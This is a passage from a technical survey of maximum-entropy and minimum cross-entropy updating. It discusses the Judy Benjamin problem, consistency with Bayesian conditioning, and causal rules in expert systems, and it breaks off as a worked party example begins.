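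The argument counts against always answering 1/2, but it doesn't single out 0.467. Van Fraassen, R. I. G. Hughes and Gilbert Harman showed in 1986 that two other measures of change also agree with Jeffrey's rule and give different answers for Judy. Eva and colleagues extend this result to an infinite family of such measures. The table gives the probability of Red under four of them.

| Quantity minimised | Officer says 3/4 | Officer says 7/8 | Officer says 1 |
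|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Σ q log(q/p) | 0.467 | 0.422 | 0.333 |
| Hellinger distance, Σ (√q − √p)² | 0.483 | 0.454 | 0.333 |
| Chi-squared, Σ (q − p)²/p | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.333 |
| Inverse cross-entropy, Σ p log(p/q) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333, by conditioning |

The last entry needs a separate rule because inverse cross-entropy is infinite for every candidate that gives zero probability to a quadrant Judy had considered possible.

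Even the limiting case is open to dispute. Bovens (2010) analysed it separately in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*. According to Eva and colleagues, Bovens also concluded that the probability of Red should change, but later retracted the analysis.

### Conditioning on what the officer believes

Van Fraassen treats the message as a constraint on Judy's beliefs. Grove and Halpern treat it as a true statement about the officer's beliefs, so Judy can condition on it. This requires a larger set of possibilities that includes what the officer might believe as well as where Judy might be.

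They assume that the officer has a probability for each quadrant, and that Judy initially considers every such set of probabilities equally likely. He always reports only his probability of Headquarters given Red, slightly rounded. Judy trusts him, so her probability for a quadrant is the average of the values he might hold. Under these assumptions, the officer's probability for Blue is independent of the figure he reports, so Judy's probability for Red stays at 1/2 whatever he says.

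This also answers Williams, because the officer can be nearly certain in two ways. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, calculates both within Grove and Halpern's model. If the officer reports that his probability for the Red Second Company area is close to zero, the probability of Red falls to about 1/3. If he reports that his probability of Headquarters given Red is close to 1, the probability of Red stays at 1/2. Only the first report is evidence for Blue, because an officer who doubts that Benjamin is in Red at all is more likely to make it.

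The weak point is the assumed distribution over the officer's beliefs. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that "uniform" has no unique meaning here, and that Judy's correct response depends on details the story leaves out. McCutcheon adds that their choice of distribution is unrealistic because it makes the officer's probability for Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001. An officer with good evidence that Judy is in Red would give Blue a probability close to zero, and it is not that unlikely that the officer has such evidence.

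### Holding the condition fixed

Douven and Romeijn (2009) argue in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* that Judy can update with an existing method, Jeffrey's rule. The message fixes the 3-to-1 odds within Red, and the story suggests that the probability of Red should not change. Together these give the new probabilities that Jeffrey's rule requires for three exclusive alternatives: 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company. Douven and Romeijn also describe Richard Bradley's "Adams conditioning", a special case of Jeffrey's rule that always keeps the probability of the condition fixed.

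Jon Williamson objected that this assumes the answer. Douven and Romeijn replied that stating an intuition does not beg the question, and supported the intuition with an example. Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel, indoors if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party has reserved the indoor area in case of rain, and tells Sarah that they can't have drinks there if it rains. Sarah should not conclude that rain has become less likely.

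Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah has learned more than the conditional. Suppose she gives rain a 30% probability and, independently, gives a 10% probability to the indoor area being unavailable. If she conditions only on "rain and drinks will not both happen", the probability of rain falls to about 4%, because rain is now possible only if the indoor area is unavailable. If she instead conditions on the indoor area being unavailable, the probability of rain stays at 30%. The intuition is correct, but it depends on knowing why Marian made the statement.

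Other conditionals should change the probability of their condition. In another example from Douven and Romeijn, Kate thinks that Henry may have robbed a jeweller but doubts that he would shoot anyone. A police inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. She becomes more confident that Henry is not the robber. For such cases, Douven and Romeijn use a Hellinger distance with weights that express how reluctant a person is to change each probability. In one numerical example, the probability of the condition falls from 0.80 to 0.71, 0.28 or 0.13 when the weight on the atoms in which the conclusion is true is 1, 5 or 100. They suggest that choosing the weights may be an art, which gives a programmer little guidance.

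McCutcheon finds an inconsistency in always keeping the condition's probability fixed. "If you are in Red, you are certainly not in Second Company" and "If you are not in Red Headquarters, you are certainly not in Red Second Company" both exclude only the Red Second Company quadrant. Yet Blue's probability is 1/2 if the first condition keeps its old probability of 1/2, and 3/4 if the second keeps its old probability of 3/4.

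### The case for inverse cross-entropy

Minimising inverse cross-entropy gives the same answer as Adams conditioning for any conditional probability short of certainty. Ordinary cross-entropy weights the change within Red by Red's new probability, so making Red less likely reduces the total. Inverse cross-entropy weights it by Red's old probability, which is fixed at 1/2, so changing Red's probability doesn't reduce the total.

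Eva and colleagues give an independent argument for this measure. They say that, of the distributions that satisfy the message, Judy should adopt the one with the highest expected accuracy under her old beliefs. If accuracy means logarithmic loss, this means minimising inverse cross-entropy. The expected loss is 1.458 if the probability of Red stays at 0.5 and 1.460 if it falls to 0.467. Under the Brier score, the best probability for Red would be 0.444, but Eva and colleagues reject the resulting update because it conflicts with Jeffrey's rule in simpler cases. Inverse cross-entropy is the only member of their family that also minimises expected loss under a standard scoring rule.

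A proofs version of their paper had tried to justify the opposite answer, which ordinary cross-entropy gives. McCutcheon (2019), in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization*, identified problems with that version, and they thank him in the final version for correcting an error at this point in the argument. In the corrected argument, Judy still compares the candidates using the beliefs that the message is about to correct. Someone who thinks she should judge them by her new beliefs has no reason to accept this argument.

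Inverse cross-entropy has other drawbacks. If a program uses it for uncertain messages and conditioning for certain ones, the probability of Red stays at 0.5 when the officer says 0.999 but drops to 1/3 when he says 1. Eva and colleagues accept this jump because only the second message excludes one way of being in Red. Inverse cross-entropy also creates correlations that nobody has stated, as in the earlier example with P(A) = P(B) = 0.9. A program that adopted it to satisfy the intuition about Judy would lose the automatic independences that make maximum entropy practical for large rule sets.

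Even Eva and colleagues want the probability of the condition to change in some cases. They imagine a scientist, Lena, who calculates that a hypothesis H makes an experimental outcome E improbable. An assistant then finds a mistake in the calculation and shows that H makes E very probable. Lena should become more confident in H if she expected E, less confident if she doubted E, and stay equally confident if she had no view about E. To get these results, Eva and colleagues have Lena first decide whether her confidence in H should rise, fall or stay the same, then add that as a constraint and minimise inverse cross-entropy.

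If Lena enters her probability for E as a rule, maximum entropy gives the same three directions without that extra decision. Suppose she replaces P(E|H) = 0.1 with P(E|H) = 0.9.

| P(E), entered as a rule | P(H) under the old figure | P(H) under the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

A corrected rule can therefore raise the probability of its condition when other rules connect it to something the expert knows, but Judy's message has no such connections.

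### Defences of the lower figure

Lukits, in *Information theory and partial belief reasoning*, defends information theory as a far-reaching generalisation of conditioning. To model Judy's case by counting, he divides the map into many small pieces of equal area and considers every set of pieces that contains three times as many from Red Headquarters as from Red Second Company. A typical set of this kind contains about 61% of the Red Headquarters pieces, 20% of the Red Second Company pieces and half of the Blue pieces, so Red makes up about 45% of it.

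This supports a fall, though to slightly below 0.467, and shows that the fall does not depend on using logarithms. But it assumes that all sets of pieces are equally likely, which is much like the assumption behind maximum entropy, and nothing in the story resembles drawing a set of pieces at random.

In *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, Vasudevan (2020) interprets the update as charity towards Judy's informant rather than an attempt to be as uncertain as possible. Judy assumes that his report leaves out no relevant information. This fits an officer who has time to say all he knows, but the radio fails mid-exchange. It is also hard to derive 0.467 from this assumption. If the officer's only evidence concerned the two Red areas, his report would also be complete, and Judy could reasonably keep the probability of Red at 0.5.

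McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, examines the example that led Vasudevan to this reading and adds one that supports inverse cross-entropy. He gives a different account of what the cross-entropy answer assumes. If each measure has an example that suits it, the choice between them must depend on the circumstances of the report.

Huisman (2014), in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, concludes that Judy's rational response is a family of distributions rather than a single one, and he extends this to all the cases that people usually handle by minimising relative entropy. A family accurately reflects how little information the message contains. But the message alone is compatible with almost any probability of Red, so a useful range requires some further assumption about the officer. In an expert system, the proposal would also replace the single answer of stage two with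 a range whenever the case data are uncertain facts about overlapping propositions.

### What lies behind the officer's figure

The same message can be true for different reasons. Suppose the officer starts with Judy's probabilities and then gets one piece of evidence that makes his probability of Headquarters given Red 3/4. The table shows three ways this could happen. If Judy knew which applied, she could adopt his probabilities.

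| The officer's evidence | Blue | Red Headquarters | Red Second Company | P(Red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where patrols that stray into Red end up | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Silence from a sensor in Red Second Company that detects two patrols in three | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| A sighting three times as likely from Red Headquarters as from any other quadrant | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

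The records are evidence only about how Red divides, so the probability of Red stays at 0.5, as Douven and Romeijn say. The silent sensor is evidence against one part of Red, so it lowers the probability of Red. The sighting is evidence for one part of Red and raises that probability, which minimum cross-entropy can never do from this message alone.

The answer also depends on what else the officer could have said. McCutcheon notes that his opening words, "I don't know whether or not you have strayed", imply that he has not ruled out Blue. Suppose Judy had thought there was a 10% chance that he would tell her she was definitely in Red, and no chance that he would tell her she was definitely in Blue. Learning only that he can't rule out Blue then lowers the probability of Red from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9, or 0.444. Two officers who report the same 3/4 can therefore justify different answers if one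 always mentions when he has excluded a territory and the other never does.

The answer also depends on how much evidence the officer is likely to have. McCutcheon simulates the officer's changing probabilities as a poker game between four players, one for each quadrant, who start with equal stakes. A quadrant's probability is its player's share of the money, and the officer has excluded a quadrant if its player runs out. When the officer reports 3/4 and has not excluded Blue, Red's probability averages 0.473 if the game can last up to 75,000 hands and 0.508 if it can last up to 250,000. The longer game represents an officer with more evidence. The first result is close to the cross-entropy answer and the second is slightly above 1/2. McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical solution, because the story doesn't determine how much evidence Judy should expect the officer to have.

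### What this means for an expert's rules

An expert who says that 90% of patients with a symptom have a disease is usually in the position of the officer with the records. The figure comes from experience of patients who have the symptom and doesn't indicate how many people have it. Experts tend to write rules about conditions that come up often enough to matter, so the existence of a rule is weak evidence that its condition is common. Stage one instead lowers the probability of the symptom from 0.5 to 0.41.

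One such reduction would matter little, but the reductions accumulate as the expert adds rules. Suppose that an expert states ten rules about one disease, each giving a probability of 0.9 for a different finding in patients who have it. Each rule multiplies the odds of the disease by 0.69, so together they lower its maximum-entropy prior probability from 50% to 2.5%. If a patient has three of the ten findings and nobody has checked the rest, stage two gives a 13% chance of the disease. With the 50% prior, it would give 85%.

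SPIRIT's "ground" option can prevent this, since it amounts to Adams conditioning for a single rule. But while Judy based her initial 1/2 on knowing roughly where she might be, the program's initial 1/2 comes only from the list of atoms. Holding the condition's probability fixed would therefore preserve a value that nobody believes. Where the condition is a cause of the conclusion, there is a further reason not to let the rule change the condition's probability, but this still doesn't determine the right value.

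The expert can supply it by stating how common the condition is. Eva and colleagues prove that if a constraint keeps the condition at its old probability, every measure in their family gives the same distribution. If Judy enters P(Red) = 0.5 along with the officer's figure, cross-entropy, its inverse and the Hellinger distance all give 0.375 and 0.125 for the Red quadrants and 0.25 for each Blue one. If the expert states a different base rate, such as 5% for the disease with ten findings, further rules of this kind leave it at 5%, however many findings they describe. The expert must provide one extra number for each condition, and may have no good estimate for a condition that combines several symptoms. In that case, the program should at least display the probability that stage one assigned to the condition, so that the expert can reject an absurd value.

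## Whether the procedure agrees with Bayesian conditioning

A program that adopts a rule by maximum entropy might in principle be conditioning on the event "the expert stated this rule". If so, the current probability of any event must equal the average of its possible later probabilities, each weighted by the current probability of the news that would lead to it. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed in 1971 that maximum entropy meets this requirement only in a trivial case.

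### One rule whose strength is still unknown

Suppose a program starts from the uniform distribution over the four atoms of A and C, so P(A) is 0.5, and an expert is about to state the strength p of the rule P(C|A) = p. Under the one-rule formula from stage one, P(A) stays at 0.5 if the expert says 0.5 and falls otherwise. To pass the test, the possible new values of P(A) must average 0.5, and since none exceeds 0.5, this requires the program to have assigned probability 1 to a strength of 0.5. The rule then adds nothing, because it already holds in the uniform distribution. If the program had treated every strength from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average would be 0.45.

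Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. A report lowers P(A) only if it is less likely when A is true than when A is false, so this would have to hold for reports of every strength other than 0.5. But the expert will state some strength in either case. The probabilities of all the possible reports therefore sum to 1 whether A is true or false, and they cannot all be smaller when A is true.

Teddy Seidenfeld extended the result to other starting distributions. The fall seen in the Judy Benjamin problem also occurs with these distributions, unless the condition was already certain.

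A base rate removes the conflict for a single rule. Suppose the expert's constraints keep P(A) fixed at 0.05. A strength of 0.1 then makes P(A & C) 0.005, and a strength of 0.9 makes it 0.045. If the program assigns these two strengths equal probability, the average is 0.025, which was the value before the expert stated the rule. P(A) also stays the same, so the program could have reached either distribution by conditioning.

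### Averages of three or more values

Friedman and Shimony's own argument concerned a physical system about which one knows only the possible energies. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (Yu, 2025) restates it for a die. Someone who knows only that the die has six faces gives each a probability of 1/6. If she then learns that the expected score is 5, maximum entropy assigns probabilities of 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255 and 0.478 to the scores 1 through 6, respectively.

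Scores 1 and 6 together now have a probability of 0.499, up from 1/3. An expected score of 2 would reverse the list and give the same total. In general, each probability is a fixed multiple of the one before, so the probabilities lie on a convex curve, and every expected score except 3.5 raises the probability of "1 or 6". The agent therefore passes the averaging test only if she was certain that she would learn an expected score of 3.5.

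The result drew several replies. Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, argued that it showed consistency with Bayes' equation, not inconsistency. Arthur Hobson argued that even a prediction with probability one is only the best the data allow and may turn out wrong. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, stood by the criticism, and Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejected Hobson's defence and extended the original argument. The extended theorem covers any quantity with at least three possible values. With only two values, the average fixes each one's probability, and the update is Jeffrey's rule.

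The critics have the stronger argument. Someone who knows nothing about a die can reasonably expect an average score of 3.5 and still suspect that the die is biased. The theorem requires her to rule out any bias that would change the average, which is a much stronger assumption than expecting 3.5.

### Updating that Gaifman and Vasudevan call deceptive

The averaging test assumes that the agent has higher-order probabilities, in this case probabilities for what the expert might say about other probabilities. A defender of minimum cross-entropy updating can decline to assign them. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, give an argument that does not need them. They call an updating method deceptive if some event loses probability under every possible report that changes the agent's probabilities. For minimum cross-entropy updating on a rule P(C|A)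 = p, that event is A.

They illustrate the problem with an agent named Ann, who knows that her method has this property. Her P(A) is 0.5, and the strength of the rule is already written on a piece of paper. She bets $1 on A at even odds. After reading the rule's strength, she bets $1 against A at odds that are fair under her new probability.

| Strength on the paper | New P(A) | Ann's result if A is true | Ann's result if A is false |
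|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.479 | 0 | −$0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.409 | 0 | −$0.31 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0 | −$0.50 |

Ann can never gain from the two bets and may lose. To see this, she only has to think that the strength may differ from 0.5; she doesn't have to estimate how likely each strength is. If she takes that possibility seriously, 0.5 is not really her degree of belief in A, and if she dismisses it, she has no reason to read the paper.

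Deceptiveness is a worse fault than failing the averaging test, because some updates fail the test without being deceptive. Gaifman and Vasudevan prove that, starting from the uniform distribution, an event can lose probability under every reported average only if its own average equals the overall one. On an ordinary die, the scores from 2 to 5 average 3.5 and always lose. On a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, no smaller set of faces has the overall average of 23/6, so no event always loses. (Their own example has a 7 in place of the 8, but it does not work. Its faces 2, 4 and 5 have the same average as all six, and they do always lose probability.)

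### Choosing a prior instead of updating one

Ann's predicament need not arise in stage one. If the uniform distribution is only a device for calculating p₀ and nobody believes it, p₀ contradicts no earlier belief. Gaifman and Vasudevan accept this distinction between a device and a belief, but find a related problem with choosing a prior this way.

Their agent Abe has not yet assigned any probabilities. A bag contains apples and pears, some expensive and some cheap, and Abe will soon learn what proportion of the apples are expensive. He can already work out that his probability of drawing an apple will then be at most 0.5, so he prefers a bet on a pear merely because he is going to learn something about apples. If he asks about the pears instead, he will prefer a bet on an apple. If the proportion he learns is 0.9, his probability of drawing an apple is 0.41 when he asked about apples and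 0.59 when he asked about pears.

In an expert system, this problem comes from the expert's choice of rules. A 90% rule makes a symptom less likely than not if it is about patients with the symptom, and more likely than not if it is about patients without it. Gaifman and Vasudevan conclude that when the choice of question is arbitrary, some of the resulting probabilities may express the agent's beliefs, but the whole distribution does not. This seems right, and it means that if no one has stated a base rate for a condition, its probability is one of the least trustworthy numbers in p₀.

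Jaynes had a more basic objection to Friedman and Shimony. In his view, a statement about a probability distribution can serve as a constraint, but one cannot condition on it, because it does not describe an event in the space of outcomes. For example, "the expected score is 5" is not a possible result of throwing a die. On this view, the statement has no prior probability, so the averaging test does not apply.

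This answers the theorem on its own terms but not Ann's bets, since the number on a piece of paper is an ordinary fact. Gaifman and Vasudevan suggest that Jaynes escapes the bets because he never used maximum entropy to update. On their reading, he chose a prior by maximum entropy, conditioned on events as long as he thought the constraints were complete, and started again with a new prior when the evidence showed that they were not.

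The two-stage procedure follows much the same pattern, but Jaynes also required the constraints to include all the physical influences at work. He could argue that they did for a die, because hollowing out the spots removes more ivory from the 6 than from the 1, and opposite faces differ by one, three or five spots. This imbalance should make the probabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the score, so the average score is the natural quantity to constrain. No comparable argument supports a physician's rules, because they record the connections that someone happened to know and write down.

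### A sample that turns out unusual

Conditioning does give the maximum-entropy answer in one situation. Suppose each of 100 patients independently had an equal chance of any of the four combinations of symptom and disease. Someone then counts them and reports that exactly 90% of those with the symptom have the disease. The number with the symptom must be a multiple of ten, and counting the possibilities gives three likely values.

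| Patients with the symptom | Of these, with the disease | Probability given the report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 8% |
| 40 | 36 | 79% |
| 50 | 45 | 13% |

On average, 40.6 of the 100 patients have the symptom, so a patient picked at random has it with probability 0.406. As the sample grows, this probability approaches 0.409, the stage-one figure. P(A) falls because the same lopsided split is more likely to occur by chance in a smaller group. If each patient with the symptom has an even chance of the disease, 36 cases in 40 are about 44 times as likely as 45 in 50.

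Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved a general theorem of this kind. In its simplest form, X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 1 to m. If we condition on their average being α, then as n grows

P(X₁ = x) → e^(λx) / Σ e^(λi),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to m and λ makes the expected value equal to α. The right-hand side is the maximum-entropy distribution with that expected value. If the draws come from some other distribution, the limit is the distribution with the least cross-entropy relative to it.

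The proof multiplies the probability of each value x by e^(λx) and rescales, with λ chosen so that the new mean is α. This changes the probability of every sequence with total nα by the same factor, so the conditional probabilities given that total stay the same. Under the new probabilities, learning that a large sample has average α barely changes the probabilities for any single member, because α is already the expected average. Given that total, X₁ therefore has approximately the new probabilities.

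The theorem needs some regularity conditions. If the only possible values are 0, π and 5, an average of exactly π forces every draw to be π. Oscar Lanford's version avoids this by conditioning on a range of averages. If the average of many fair die rolls lies between 5 and 5.5, the distribution of a single roll approaches the one for an average of 5, the end of the range nearer to the fair die's mean of 3.5. Csiszar, Cover and Choi remark that one can read the theorem as a justification of maximum entropy.

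This justification applies to an expert's rule only if the rule reports frequencies in one large sample and the patient is a random member of that sample. The sample must also come from a population whose proportions are already known, so that the reported frequencies are a coincidence. In the example, the probability of the report was about one in a billion, and a patient with the symptom from outside the 100 would still have only an even chance of having the disease. But a physician who states a 90% rule means that the symptom and the disease go together in patients generally, not just in one sample.

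The theorem fits stage two better, because p₀ can stand for a population with known statistics there. Jaeger (1995), in *Minimum Cross-Entropy Reasoning*, separates statistical statements from degrees of belief about an individual. In one of his examples, 10% of the applicants a company interviews get a job, and a particular applicant thinks she has a 0.6 chance of an interview. If nobody gets a job without an interview, her chance of a job is 0.06. Jaeger presents a statistical model of how such beliefs combine with background statistics, and shows that it justifies minimising cross-entropy as a rule for default inference.

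Jaeger's *A logic for inductive probabilistic Reasoning* later treated the method as a generalisation of direct inference, the step from "70% of As are Bs" to a probability of 0.7 that a particular A is a B. His treatment supports revising population statistics to fit beliefs about one person, but it gives no reason to think that the maximum-entropy prior contains the right population statistics.

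### Which larger space to condition in

Brian Skyrms used the limit theorem in 1985 to argue that maximum entropy is a special case of conditioning. To condition on "the expected score is 5", one enlarges the space from single die rolls to very long sequences of rolls and keeps only the sequences that average 5. Seidenfeld replied with Friedman and Shimony's result. Nearly all sequences in the enlarged space average about 3.5, so the agent was already practically certain of an average near 3.5 before conditioning.

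The two arguments are about the same situation. Conditioning on long sequences is consistent, and it passes the averaging test because every informative report had a probability close to zero.

Yu defends Skyrms with a dilemma. Every enlarged space assigns some prior probabilities to future evidence. If this is objectionable, conditioning cannot handle such information at all. If it is not, Friedman and Shimony's theorem is harmless. Yu adds that an event with probability zero in an infinite space may still be possible, so the agent can learn that the average is 5 and revise her beliefs. This is a philosophical argument about how to interpret the theorem and does not refute it.

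The first half of the dilemma is sound, but Yu also holds that there is little qualitative difference between one set of prior probabilities for evidence and another. Yu's example of a deliberately arbitrary method suggests otherwise. The method puts all the probability on the whole scores nearest to the reported average, and an agent who uses it passes the averaging test if she thinks the report is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The method restricts what she can expect, but she can still expect to learn something.

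For a medical rule, suppose every set of proportions for the four combinations of symptom and disease is equally likely, as in Grove and Halpern's model of Judy Benjamin. The chance that the rule's strength exceeds 0.9 is then 10%, and P(A) stays at 0.5 whatever the strength. Experts write rules because they expect strengths well away from 0.5, so this model describes their situation better than a long sequence of patients in which the four combinations have known, equal probabilities.

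### How the report came about

Careless conditioning can give a wrong answer even when the information is certain. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2002) discuss a puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. Conditioning on "b will die" lowers a's chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2, although the jailer could have named someone whether or not a was to die. The correct answer depends on how the jailer chooses when both b and c are to die.

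Grünwald and Halpern distinguish the "naive" space, which contains only the outcomes, from the "sophisticated" space, which also describes who would report what and when. They ask under what conditions a simple update in the naive space gives the same answer as conditioning in the sophisticated one.

| The report gives | Simple update | When it agrees with conditioning on having received the report |
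|---|---|---|
| A certain fact | Conditioning | The report is equally likely in every atom in which the fact is true |
| New probabilities for exclusive alternatives | Jeffrey's rule | Within each alternative, the report is equally likely in every atom |
| New probabilities for overlapping propositions | Minimum cross-entropy | No general condition |

The condition in the first row always holds if the possible reports exclude one another, as with accurate yes-or-no answers to a question that the program asks every patient. It can fail if patients choose which symptoms to mention.

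As an example of the failure in the last row, suppose two symptoms are independent and each has probability 0.5. A physician will report a new probability of either 0.7 for each symptom or 0.3 for each, with equal probability. Minimum cross-entropy keeps the symptoms independent, so the probability that the patient has both becomes 0.49 or 0.09. These average 0.29, but the prior value was 0.25. Under conditioning, the two values would have to average 0.25, as 0.45 and 0.05 do.

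Grünwald and Halpern prove that with two possible reports of this type, minimum cross-entropy disagrees with conditioning unless each report is "Jeffrey-like", meaning that imposing one of its two probabilities makes the other hold automatically. With more reports, agreement is possible only if the prior probabilities of the reports satisfy equations that almost all choices violate. Jeffrey's rule can agree with conditioning whatever the prior probabilities of the reports, provided that all the reports concern the same exclusive alternatives and rule none of them out.

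These theorems make the method look slightly worse than it is for medical use. Conditioning multiplies each atom's probability by the probability of the report given that atom, while minimum cross-entropy multiplies it by one factor per symptom. The two updates therefore agree for a particular report exactly when the report's probability is a product of one factor per symptom. This is true if two separate examinations produce the two figures, the result of each depends only on its own symptom, and the figures are correct final probabilities. Such independence is mathematically a special case, but examinations can be designed to come close to it. In the example, the physician always moved both figures together, so they could not have come from separate examinations of independent symptoms.

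### Where the conflict lies in the two stages

Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, describe Bayesian updating as a special case of relative-entropy updating and conclude that the two are completely compatible. This is correct when the case data are certain, because the second stage then conditions p₀ on the facts. Friedman and Shimony's theorem concerns information that is not an event in the original space, such as the strength of a rule, so the conflict arises mainly in the first stage. A related difficulty arises in the second stage when the facts are uncertain and concern overlapping propositions.

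While the rules stay fixed, answers given with certainty pass the averaging test. In the pregnancy example, the prior probability of pregnancy is 0.367. It rises to 0.4 if the patient has the symptoms and falls to 0.333 if not. The program gives the symptoms a probability of 0.498, so the weighted average is again 0.367. If the physician then adds a rule, the old probabilities need not be the average of the new ones.

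## Rules that state causes and effects

Many rules in an expert system describe how causes produce effects, and adding such a rule can change the probabilities of the causes. In the standard example, Al, Bill and Clyde are invited to a party, and A, B and C are the propositions that they attend. Al and Bill decide independently, without knowing Clyde's plans. Clyde does not want to see the two of them together, so he will phone the host beforehand and stay home if both have accepted. The puzzle is named after Judea Pearl, who first used it as a counterexample to maximum entropy, but Janzing (2021) notes in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* that Norman Dalkey discovered it.

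Without any rules, the eight atoms are equally likely, and A and B are independent. Clyde's policy, P(C|A & B) = 0, excludes one atom, and maximum entropy gives each of the other seven a probability of 1/7. P(A) falls from 1/2 to 3/7. Bill's chance of attending becomes 1/3 if Al attends and 1/2 if he doesn't, even though neither of them knows about the policy and so can't react to it. The two-condition formula from stage one produces the same dependence.

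Al's and Bill's attendance remain dependent even when Clyde's behaviour is described more fully. Hunter (1989), in *Causality and maximum entropy updating*, set Clyde's probability of attending at 0.1 if both Al and Bill attend, 0.5 if only one does and 0.8 if neither does. Maximum entropy weights each combination of Al's and Bill's attendance by e^H(p), where p is Clyde's probability of attending, so combinations that make Clyde less predictable get more weight. As a result, Bill's probability of attending is 0.41 if Al attends and 0.55 if Al doesn't.

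### Knowing a mechanism and hearing some news

Janzing points out that the seven-atom distribution is correct in a different situation. Suppose we know nothing about Clyde's policy, and a guest tells us only that the three men were not all there. Conditioning on this fact gives each remaining atom a probability of 1/7, and A and B should become dependent, because Al's presence is now some evidence that Bill was absent. The guest's remark excludes the same atom as Clyde's policy, but it describes how one evening turned out, while the policy describes how Clyde's decision depends on the other two, whatever they decide.

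Medical rules can be ambiguous in the same way. Let A and B be diseases and C a symptom, and suppose a clinic has no patients with all three. If the two diseases together suppress the symptom, the rule describes a mechanism and gives no reason to think the diseases are related. If the clinic instead sends every patient with all three to a larger hospital, the remaining patients are less likely to have B if they have A, and the program should treat A and B as dependent.

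Janzing's example is a ball that rolls through channels with three openings at the top and three at the bottom. Top opening 1 leads to bottom opening 2 or 3, while top openings 2 and 3 both lead to bottom opening 1, so there are four possible routes. If someone drops the ball in at the top, each top opening should have a probability of 1/3. Treating the four routes as equally likely gives top opening 1 a probability of 1/2, because two of the routes start there. Yet 1/2 is reasonable if we don't know which way the ball rolled. If it entered at the bottom, the probability that it came out at top opening 1 is 2/3, because two of the three bottom openings lead there.

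### Which networks maximum entropy reproduces

By Lukasiewicz's theorem, mentioned in stage one, maximum entropy recovers a Bayesian network's distribution from its tables of conditional probabilities if the network is a tree, in which no variable has more than one direct cause. This is because the probability of the first cause and the table for its effect fix the joint distribution of the two, and repeating this step down the tree fixes the joint distribution of every cause and its direct effect. Only the relations between more distant variables remain open, and entropy is greatest when those variables are connected only through the tree.

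If an effect has two causes, the tables give the probability of each cause but not their joint distribution. Suppose Al and Bill each attend with probability 0.5, and Clyde tosses a coin unless both have accepted. The network gives P(A & B) = 0.25. Maximum entropy gives 0.5/(1 + √2), or 0.207, from the same numbers, because Clyde's decision is less uncertain when both of the others attend. In the Judy Benjamin problem, stating a base rate for the condition was enough to keep its probability from shifting. Here the expert would also have to state P(A & B), and for ten causes the joint distribution requires 1,023 numbers.

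Missing tables cause trouble even in a tree. In the alarm example from stage one, no rule connects the burglary (A) to the alarm (B), so P(B|A) equals P(B). This depends on the probability u that the daughter of the owner, Mr. Holmes, phones him if the alarm sounds. P(B) falls from 0.5 for u = 0.5 to 0.33 for u = 1. If Holmes replaced his daughter with a device that always phones him, the program would therefore assign a lower probability to the alarm sounding during a burglary. Lukasiewicz proved that the maximum-entropy distribution still has all the independences of the tree in such cases, so only the probabilities it assigns are at fault.

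One of Janzing's examples, put in medical terms, shows how large this effect can become. A disease has N stages, and a patient can reach each stage only after the one before. This leaves N + 1 possible histories, and if the expert states nothing else, maximum entropy makes them equally likely. All but one include the first stage, so the probability of having the disease is N/(N + 1). This is 0.75 for a disease with three stages and 0.9 for one with nine, although the later stages can't cause the first.

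### Rules as counterfactuals

Hunter's remedy was to treat the rule as a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if a condition were met, and to assign a probability to that statement instead of using a conditional probability. P(C|A & B) = 0 concerns only the evenings when Al and Bill both attend. Clyde's policy is that he would stay home if they both attended, and this is true even on an evening when neither of them goes out.

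Counting Clyde's possible policies shows why this works. A policy specifies whether he attends for each of the four combinations of A and B, so there are 16 policies. Pairing each policy with each combination gives 64 equally likely possibilities. The rule excludes the eight policies under which Clyde would attend if Al and Bill both did, and it excludes them whether or not Al and Bill actually attend. That leaves 32 possibilities, and both men attend in eight of them, so P(A & B) is still 0.25, and A and B are still independent.

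Hunter's formal version uses rankings of the atoms instead of policies. On the usual reading of counterfactuals, the top atom in a ranking is the one that actually occurs. "If both attended, Clyde would not" is true if A & B & ¬C ranks above A & B & C. Half of the 40,320 rankings of eight atoms meet this condition, and among them P(A & B) is again 0.25. According to Lukasiewicz, Hunter proved that updating on counterfactuals of this kind creates no new dependence between the causes of an effect, however many there are.

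The number of policies grows so fast that ten causes give 2^1,024, too many for any program to list. Hunter also remarked that one can sometimes get the same result more simply by keeping the joint distribution of the causes at its old value and minimising cross-entropy subject to the rules about the effect.

### Causes first, then effects

Lukasiewicz turned this remark into a general method called sequential maximum entropy. The expert draws arrows from causes to effects, and the program lists the variables so that every cause comes before its effects. For each variable in order, the program then maximises entropy subject to the rules whose conclusion is that variable, while holding fixed the probabilities it has already computed.

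For the party, the steps are:

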